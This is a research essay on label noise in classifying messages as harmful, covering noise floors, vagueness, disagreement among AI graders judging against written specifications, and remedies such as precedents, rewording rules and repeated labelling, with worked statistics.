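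A test can also have a noise floor close to zero. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a test whose correct answers should follow from a constitution, a written set of principles for a model. A language model that could read the constitution gave the expected answer to 98.3% of 240 questions, including all of those in the hardest group, so the text evidently settles nearly all of them. Human reviewers also checked the answers, but each question received only one human verdict, so we do not know how often a reviewer would have given a different verdict the second time.

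### Does label noise prevent a system from learning?

Random variation in a person's labels matters less when a system learns from many similar cases, because the system can learn her usual answer even if many of the labels differ from it. Suppose she labels 11 nearly identical messages, and has a 70% chance of labelling each one "harmful". Any one label has a 30% chance of differing from her usual answer, but the majority of the 11 will be "harmful" 92% of the time. With 101 messages, the figure is more than 99.9%.

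Testing is different. More test items give a more precise estimate of the error rate, but a perfect system will still miss 30% of the labels for messages like these. Noise also makes differences between systems look smaller. If a system gives the wrong verdict on a share w of the items, and the best verdict misses each item with probability e, then

measured error = e + w(1 − 2e).

| Share of wrong verdicts (w) | Measured error when e is 20% |
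|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 32% |

If a developer cuts a system's rate of wrong verdicts from 10% to zero, its measured score will rise by only 6 points. The better system still tends to score higher, so a noisy test can rank systems if it has enough items.

Learning from contested cases may even help a system. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, cites research in which language systems coped better with unfamiliar kinds of text after training on ambiguous examples. In other studies she cites, systems sometimes got worse when researchers kept only the examples that people agreed about. She considers the evidence on how to learn from varied labels incomplete, because researchers in different areas have tested different methods on different tasks.

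The argument that noise hardly affects learning only works if the noise is random. If a labeller applies "harmful" more broadly because harmful messages have become rare, many of her labels will shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels will not cancel the shift. The system will learn the broader category. If she labels the test set under the same conditions, the test will not reveal the problem.

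### Can a borderline label be wrong?

If a labeller calls a message harmful 80% of the time, it may be unclear whether her other answers are mistakes. The noise floor is the same either way, since it is only the expected rate at which a verdict will differ from her next label. But whether those answers are mistakes does affect whether failing to match one of her labels counts against the system.

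On Raffman's theory of permissible ranges, a competent speaker can include the message one day and leave it out the next without making a mistake on either day. A system whose label differs from hers may therefore also have given a permissible answer.

Plank reaches a similar view from research on language data. She treats slips of attention as errors, but calls plausible differences between labels "human label variation". She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both hold. She suggests comparing a system's predictions with the whole distribution of human labels, as well as with the majority label. If 80% of labels call our message harmful, a system that predicts an 80% chance of that label matches the distribution exactly, though it would miss one label in five if it had to choose a single answer.

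Epistemicists would reject this because they think "harmful" has a sharp boundary, so two different answers about the same message cannot both be correct. On this view, if a labeller's impressions vary evenly around the truth, her usual answer is correct and the noise floor consists entirely of her mistakes. But if her impressions lean towards "harmless", her usual answer will be wrong for some messages near the boundary, and a system that reaches the floor will repeat those mistakes.

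Both views leave the developer with a problem. Epistemicists cannot tell her which of the borderline labels are wrong. Those who accept permissible variation have to say where it ends, or any label could count as acceptable and no system could fail the test. An answer given 1% of the time looks like a slip and one given 50% of the time does not, but no obvious line separates the two. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from real variation is an open problem.

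The choice of scoring rule affects the scores developers report. Suppose a test has 900 certain items and 100 evenly split ones. A perfect system scores about 95% if every missed label counts as an error, and 100% if either answer is acceptable for the split items.

A developer can avoid part of the dispute by deciding where the boundary should lie, as astronomers did with planets. If she writes a rule that settles a borderline case, a label that goes against the rule is an error, whatever people meant by "harmful" before. Guo and Wolfe's way of reviewing mismatches suits this approach because reviewers look for a fault in the rubric, the grader or the label, and have no category for cases where both verdicts were acceptable. OpenAI writes that models often have to act where there is no single moral answer everyone can agree on. In such cases, the company is choosing the boundary, so it cannot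 use the ordinary meaning of the words to show that the boundary is correct.

### Do model graders disagree with people more than people disagree with themselves?

A grader that always gave one person's usual verdict would still disagree with some of her fresh labels. The rate of that disagreement is the noise floor, and it is never higher than her reclassification rate. If a grader disagrees with her more often than she disagrees with herself, noise in her labels can't fully explain the disagreement. This test requires the same person to label the same items twice. Recent studies have mostly compared graders with the agreement between different people, which is an easier standard to meet.

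In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether answers violated a rubric. The grader agreed with them on 86.7% of 180 comparisons, and they agreed with each other on 88.9% of 90. These samples are so small that the gap of about 2 points could easily be due to chance. If between half and three quarters of the disagreement between these people was unstable, as in the estimates for everyday categories and text labels, they would change about 6% to 8% of their own labels when judging the same answers again. The grader disagreed with them on 13.3%, so it probably disagreed with them more often than they would with themselves. This does not prove that the grader was wrong, because it could not match all six people where their settled opinions differed.

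In other studies, human noise clearly doesn't explain all of the difference between graders and people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that ratings from nine annotators correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. The annotators varied so little that large gaps between their ratings and a grader's must come mainly from the grader.

A grader can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other, because each rater's judgments contain noise and a good grader can avoid adding noise of its own. If two raters correlate at 0.36 because they share a view and each adds independent noise, a grader that captured the shared view perfectly would correlate with each of them at 0.6. It would agree even better with their average, because averaging removes some of the noise. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026),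 a grader's scores did correlate better with the average of 16 experts than the experts' scores correlated with each other. Some researchers nevertheless treat agreement between people as a ceiling for graders. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) states that a grader cannot reasonably be expected to exceed it.

Graders also change their own verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), graders repeated their verdicts 86% of the time when their output could vary at random, and different graders agreed 76% of the time. By the method used earlier for people, about 58% of the disagreement between graders was unstable, which is close to the estimates for everyday categories. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that two graders were inconsistent over three runs of one test, scoring 0.27 and 0.51 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 0.8 is the usual standard for good agreement. These scores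 are not comparable with the 86%, which includes agreement by chance.

A grader's own variation adds to the noise in human labels. Suppose a grader usually gives the best verdict but changes 14% of its answers when it grades the same cases again. This means it departs from the best verdict about 7.6% of the time. If the noise floor is 14.6% and the two kinds of variation are unrelated, the grader will disagree with about 20% of the labels.

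### Graders' disagreement over written specifications

A detailed written specification does not ensure that graders agree. Zhang and colleagues had three models grade 5,000 answers against the full Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged a problem in 48.1% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%.

| Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
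| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

The overall kappa, in a version for more than two graders, was 0.42. Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. Gemini and o3 found problems almost equally often, yet they disagreed about 23% of the answers. Claude was stricter than o3 overall, but the figures imply that o3 objected and Claude did not for about 10% of the answers both judged. If the graders differed only in strictness, the stricter one would reject everything the more lenient one rejected, so they also seem to have used different criteria.

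The researchers' examples support this. In one, a parent asked for an outline of a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. The grader o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. In another, a model explained how banks assess loans. Claude accepted the answer as educational, but o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the spec, not from oversights.

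These rates come from requests designed to make values conflict, so graders would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations. The comparison also does not measure how often each grader would repeat its own verdict.

*SpecEval* (2025) compares graders using specifications from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two graders' average scores for the same model under the same specification could differ by more than 0.09. Changing the specification had less effect than changing the grader. Two of the graders gave slightly higher scores to answers from their own model when they used their own company's specification. Kappa between one human annotator and one grader was only 0.34.

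Disagreement between graders can help developers find unclear passages in a specification. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a process in which several models judge the same real conversations. When they disagree, another step traces the disagreement to a section of the specification and drafts a correction for a person to review. The models must come from different companies because related models may share biases and agree even where a passage is unclear.

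## What makes classifications more stable

A developer can try to make labels more stable by giving the labeller more guidance, such as an explanation of what the labels are for, stricter rules or earlier cases. The developer can also collect more answers from her without trying to influence them. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on people and others only on language models. The evidence for the rest is mostly mathematical.

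### Stating the purpose

Someone may count a television as furniture when planning the look of a living room, but not when planning its electrical sockets. The psychologists Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks argued in 1997 that categories look vague largely because experiments don't specify such purposes. On their view, people have several well-defined concepts of furniture and pick one more or less at random when they aren't told the purpose. If so, stating the purpose should make their answers more consistent.

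Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, tested whether a stated purpose makes classifications more stable. They asked 60 students at the University of Chicago to judge 24 items in each of eight categories. Twenty students had no stated purpose. Another 20 had practical purposes, such as organising a department store's stock list so that staff could find things. The other 20 had technical or quasi-legal purposes, such as drafting a regulation for vegetable farmers. Three to four weeks later, the students repeated the task with the categories in a new random order. The researchers asked them to judge afresh and not to recall their earlier answers.

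| Answers repeated at the retest | No purpose | Practical purpose | Technical purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| Fruit | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| Fish | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Insects | 89% | 94% | 89% |
| Sports | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| Sciences | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Tools | 87% | 90% | 86% |
| Furniture | 89% | 93% | 85% |
| All categories | 90% | 91% | 89% |

Stating a purpose did not make the students significantly more consistent. It also did not make them agree more with each other. Without a purpose, 18.6% of responses differed from the most common answer, compared with 17.1% with a practical purpose and 18.0% with a technical one. For items of intermediate typicality, students repeated about 82% of their answers.

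The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a improvement in consistency of five percentage points, but only a 70% chance of detecting one of three points. Students given no purpose changed only 10% of their answers, so a three-point improvement would have prevented almost a third of those changes. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate benefit, but the lack of a purpose cannot be the main reason people change their answers.

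Tools in the department-store scenario were the one clear exception. Students repeated 90% of their answers there, against 87% in the other two groups, and 17% of responses differed from the most common answer, against 21%. They also counted fewer things as tools. Furniture showed part of the same pattern, because students in that scenario were less willing to call refrigerators and dishwashers furniture. They seem to have pictured which department would sell each item, although the task concerned a stock list, not the shop's layout. The scenario reminded them of an existing classification, so they had less to decide for themselves. But with eight categories and two kinds of purpose, one or two improvements could arise by chance.

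The students given stories in the first experiment may have ignored them, so in a second experiment 40 new students explained their scenario aloud and spent a minute describing how they would decide before they classified anything. The share of nonmodal responses stayed at 17% among students with a practical purpose and rose to 21% among those with a technical one. In a third experiment, another 40 students could give a degree of membership instead of a plain yes or no. Those with a technical purpose gave all-or-nothing answers 81% of the time and those with a practical purpose 85%, a difference that was not significant. Taking the purpose seriously did not make people agree more or see sharper boundaries, but neither experiment included a retest, so they don't show whether it made each person's answers more stable.

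Hampton and colleagues had chosen purposes that did not favour any particular feature. They expect that people judging for a foundation that promotes fitness would count disco dancing as a sport and leave out chess. In unpublished experiments by Braisby and Franks, people gave more weight to an object's appearance when they took a sculptor's perspective than when they took a biologist's, which affected whether they called an Easter egg an egg. Purposes like these suggest a criterion, whereas "this is for a regulation" only indicates that the answer matters. So telling labellers that their labels will train a safety filter would probably do little to make those labels more stable. Telling them that the filter will hide messages from children under 12 might do more, but it would also change which messages they call harmful.

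### Allowing "unsure"

In the experiments on missing facts, an "unsure" option made students more consistent about general knowledge but not about categories. *The Rumsfeld Effect* explains the lack of improvement for categories with the threshold model. A person who can say "maybe" needs one threshold for "definitely yes" and another for "definitely no", and her impressions vary as much around these as around a single threshold. The paper compares her to a juror in England, where criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and civil courts require only the balance of the evidence. The higher standard does not make it easier for a jury to agree.

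In their experiment with 132 category items, students repeated 80% of their "definitely yes" answers after two weeks, 73% of their "definitely no" answers and only 54% of their "maybe" answers. Dropping the items each student first called "maybe", as a developer might do to get a stable set, would have removed 19% of the first answers. About 22% of the remaining answers would still have changed, a third of them to the opposite definite answer.

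So are people more consistent about what they are sure of? Hampton and colleagues conclude that being 100% sure is surprisingly unstable. But their measure counts a move from "sure" to "probably" as a change, even if the person still leans the same way. In a further experiment, 40 students chose between "100% sure it's true", "probably true", "probably false" and "100% sure it's false", and answered again about a week later. The published percentages for category statements allow a separate count of answers that crossed from true to false or back:

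| First answer | Crossed to the other side |
|---|---|
| 100% sure | about 13% |
| Probably | about 34% |

People classify an item the same way more often when they are sure. But they cannot reliably say which items they are sure about, since the line between "sure" and "probably" was no more stable than the line between true and false.

An "unsure" option did not make answers about moral and religious beliefs more consistent either. Forty-four students judged 30 statements such as "The death penalty is wrong", along with statements on other subjects, and judged them again later. Those who could answer only true or false repeated 91% of their answers about beliefs. For those who could also answer "unsure", the comparable figure was about 88%, which was not significantly lower.

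An "unsure" option is still useful when a labeller lacks a fact, such as the meaning of a slang word. Hampton and colleagues mention an unpublished study in which the option improved consistency when people judged the meanings of unfamiliar words. A labelling form could therefore offer "I don't understand this message" as an answer, without using it to find borderline cases.

### Keeping earlier cases in view

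When people matched colours to visible samples instead of naming them, the direction of the series no longer affected their answers. A labeller might judge messages more consistently if she could compare each new one with those she has already judged.

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, studied people whose idea of a category develops while they label. Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and repeated 81.7% of their labels on average. For six of the nine, the changes leaned significantly in one direction, which suggests that their standard had moved rather than just wavered. To help with this, the researchers let people group and tag items while labelling, so that similar items stayed together. In a controlled laboratory study, people labelled more consistently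 with this method than with ordinary labelling.

Grouping should help most when a labeller's criterion shifts, because if she has put all the satirical insults together, she can see when she is about to treat a new one differently. But if she formed the group on an unusually strict day, she may keep labelling satire strictly, and her labels will then be consistent but stricter than those she would usually give.

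Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, borrowed the idea of precedent from the courts. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 people from two other groups to rate how toxic posts were. Some participants saw written rules, while others saw the 15 most similar past cases and marked which of them applied to the new one. Software then derived the verdict from the marked cases.

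In four of the five groups, verdicts based on precedents matched the group's own verdicts more often than verdicts based on rules did, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. In the fifth, the AmItheAsshole community, the difference was 3.3 points and not statistically significant. The four significant results had p-values between 0.010 and 0.045, so with five comparisons the evidence is weaker than the size of the gains suggests.

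Participants also gave their own verdicts after looking through the past cases. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people who saw rules. They were more accurate only in AmItheAsshole, by 20 points. So looking at similar cases was mostly not enough, and accuracy improved when the chosen cases decided the outcome. This may be partly because an outcome decided this way can combine several earlier decisions, which cancels out some of their noise. Chen and Zhang measured accuracy but did not retest anyone, so people might still change their minds about which precedents apply.

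### Do written rules remove borderline cases or move them?

Most annotation projects rely on written guidelines and revise them as they go. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual cycle. Several annotators label the same documents, the project measures how often they agree, and someone rewrites the parts of the guidelines that caused disagreement. Annotators who join later practise on documents with settled labels. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) reports that guidelines are often too laborious to write in full, even for concepts that seem simple, and that the gaps lead to inconsistent labels. Screening out poor workers does not solve this, because careful people also interpret the gaps differently.

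A rule removes a borderline case if it replaces the vague word with something people can check. In Raffman's row of people, each a day younger than the last, a law that sets adulthood at 18 puts the boundary between two particular people. But if a rule defines "harmful" as "likely to cause serious distress", labellers have to decide what counts as likely and serious. The definition settles some borderline messages but makes some previously clear ones borderline.

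Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are borderline. A new rule settles 70 of them but makes 40 previously clear messages borderline. A developer who retests only the original 100 will conclude that 30 borderline messages remain, when there are 70. To find out whether a rule has reduced the number of borderline messages or only changed which ones are borderline, the developer has to test it on messages that weren't used to revise it.

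He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, did use fresh cases, but their judges were language models. Five models judged whether chatbot answers complied with 56 rules from the AI company Anthropic's constitution for its own models. For 20 of the rules, the five failed to agree on more than half of the conversations.

The researchers then tried rewording five rules on which interpretations differed most. One model judged each answer 12 times, each time using a different instruction from legal practice on how to read the rule. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for those that reduced disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. The table shows three of the rules, with averages over 5,000 new conversations.

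| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, independence and so on | Not infringe upon anyone's privacy, independence and so on | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and so on | Not promote or condone torture, slavery and so on | 0.265 | 0.027 |

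If one reading out of 12 differed from the other 11 in every conversation, the average entropy would be 0.413. An average of 0.033 would result if this happened in about 8% of conversations.

The revised torture rule, for example, forbids condoning torture but no longer requires opposing it. This settles cases such as a soup recipe. The recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so on a strict reading it breaks the original rule, but it clearly complies with the revised one. The test conversations were a random sample, and presumably few of them involved torture, so much of the improvement may come from irrelevant conversations. In relevant cases, such as a novel with a sympathetic torturer, "condone" could be as hard to apply as "oppose".

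Seven people compared the original rules with the revisions, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning for the wordings in the table. But He and colleagues acknowledge that some revisions changed the meaning, and that readings can agree without matching what the rule's author intended. All 12 readings came from one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would repeat their verdicts more often under the new wording.

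He and colleagues also tried keeping the rules unchanged and telling five models how to read them, for example narrowly or broadly. On each of the five rules tested, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction. Almost any instruction helped with a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with a rule about wanting solely to benefit humanity. Narrow and broad readings sometimes lead to opposite verdicts, so choosing an instruction also means choosing where the boundary lies.

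Better guidelines can also help a labeller match existing labels. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), revised guidelines raised a language model's match with existing labels from 0.36 to 0.58. The score combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of existing labels it found, and its maximum is 1. This is a large gain in accuracy, but someone can match existing labels more often and still label the remaining cases differently on different occasions. A direct test of consistency would have people label the same items twice under each set of guidelines.

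### Repeating labels

If a labeller's answers vary by chance, the developer can ask her several times and take the majority answer. The table shows how often the majority differs from her usual verdict, assuming her answers are independent.

| Chance that she gives her usual verdict | One label | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
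| 80% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 50% (no usual verdict) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Repeating the labelling and taking the majority works well for moderately unstable items. If she gives her usual verdict 80% of the time, the majority of five labels differs from it 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for a single label. Two such majorities, collected separately, would differ from each other about 11% of the time, compared with 32% for two single labels. If she gives her usual verdict only 60% of the time, even the majority of nine labels differs from it more than a quarter of the time. If she is evenly divided, she has no usual verdict, and the majority is equally likely to go either way however many labels are collected.

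Repetition also lowers the noise floor, but only if the test labels are majorities too. For an item in the second row, a perfect system would disagree with 20% of her single labels and 5.8% of her majority-of-five labels.

The developer can collect two labels for each message and ask for a third only when the first two differ, because otherwise the third cannot change the majority. Suppose 80% of the messages are clear, with a 99% chance that each label matches the usual verdict, and 20% are borderline, with an 80% chance. This method then takes an average of 2.08 labels per message instead of 3 and produces the same majorities.

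Repeated labels from the same labeller have to come from different occasions. If she gives five labels in one afternoon, whatever affects her judgement that day can affect all five, even if she has forgotten her earlier answers. Suppose she calls a message harmful 90% of the time on strict days and 40% on lenient ones, and half of her days are strict. Overall, she calls it harmful 65% of the time, so "harmful" is her usual verdict.

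| Labels collected | Chance of missing her usual verdict |
|---|---|
| One label | 35% |
| Majority of five from one day | 35% |
| Majority of five from five randomly chosen days | 24% |

Five labels from one day are hardly better than one, because they mainly reflect how strict or lenient the labeller was that day. A developer who looked only at how closely the five labels agreed could mistake them for a reliable measurement.

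Showing the messages in the same order each time causes a similar problem, because the majority label keeps any contrast effect between neighbouring messages. Adding labellers helps little if they all see the same order, as Mathur and colleagues found with translation ratings.

### Changing the order and the mix

Giving each labeller a new random order in each session stops the same preceding message from influencing her answer every time, but it can make her look less consistent. Suppose she calls a message harmful 80% of the time after a mild message and 60% of the time after a severe one. If the message always follows a mild one, she changes her answer on 32% of retests. If it follows a mild one half the time and a severe one half the time, her overall chance of calling it harmful is 70%, and she changes her answer on 42% of retests. Her labels are less repeatable with shuffling, but they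 no longer depend on where the developer placed the message.

In the experiment with 132 items, Hampton and colleagues gave each student the items in the same order both times, so contrast between neighbouring items could have slightly inflated the 83% consistency. Their first experiment used a new order for the retest and found 82% consistency. The two experiments used different lists of items, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of order, but it gives no sign of a large effect.

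Randomising the order of items does not help when the mix of items changes, but the developer can keep the mix constant by adding messages whose severity is clear. In the coloured-dot experiments, the group that saw a constant mix gave nearly the same answers at the end as at the beginning.

A developer comparing a system's replies from before and after training can also shuffle both sets into one batch, rather than shuffling each set separately. Labellers will then judge both sets by the same standard on average, even if that standard drifts during the session. The developer still won't know whether the standard is right, and each labeller's judgements will still vary randomly.

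### Recording how often a label occurs

A majority verdict hides how close the vote was. A message labelled "harmful" five times out of five and one labelled "harmful" three times out of five both become "harmful", although the second is much more doubtful. If the developer records the frequencies instead, a system can learn that some messages are borderline, and the developer can choose how cautious it should be. For example, a filter for a children's site might hide any message that labellers call harmful at least 30% of the time, while a filter for adults might require 70%.

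However, frequencies estimated from a few labels are imprecise. If a labeller has an 80% chance of calling a message harmful, the possible results of five independent labels have the following probabilities:

| "Harmful" labels out of five | Chance |
|---|---|
| Five | 33% |
| Four | 41% |
| Three | 20% |
| Two or fewer | 6% |

If a labeller gives a message one answer 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, five labels will all agree about a third of the time, making the message look completely clear. The estimated frequency is typically off by 18 percentage points with five labels and still by 9 points with 20. Having few labels also makes people seem more decided than they are. When a labeller is evenly divided on a message, the less common answer makes up only 31% of five labels on average.

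Recording label frequencies also doesn't correct shifts that labellers share, such as the widening of a category whose members have become rare. If four out of five labels are "harmful", the frequency alone doesn't show whether one person wavered or one of five people firmly disagreed. The developer can tell these cases apart by keeping each labeller's answers separate, with the date and the order in which she saw the messages.
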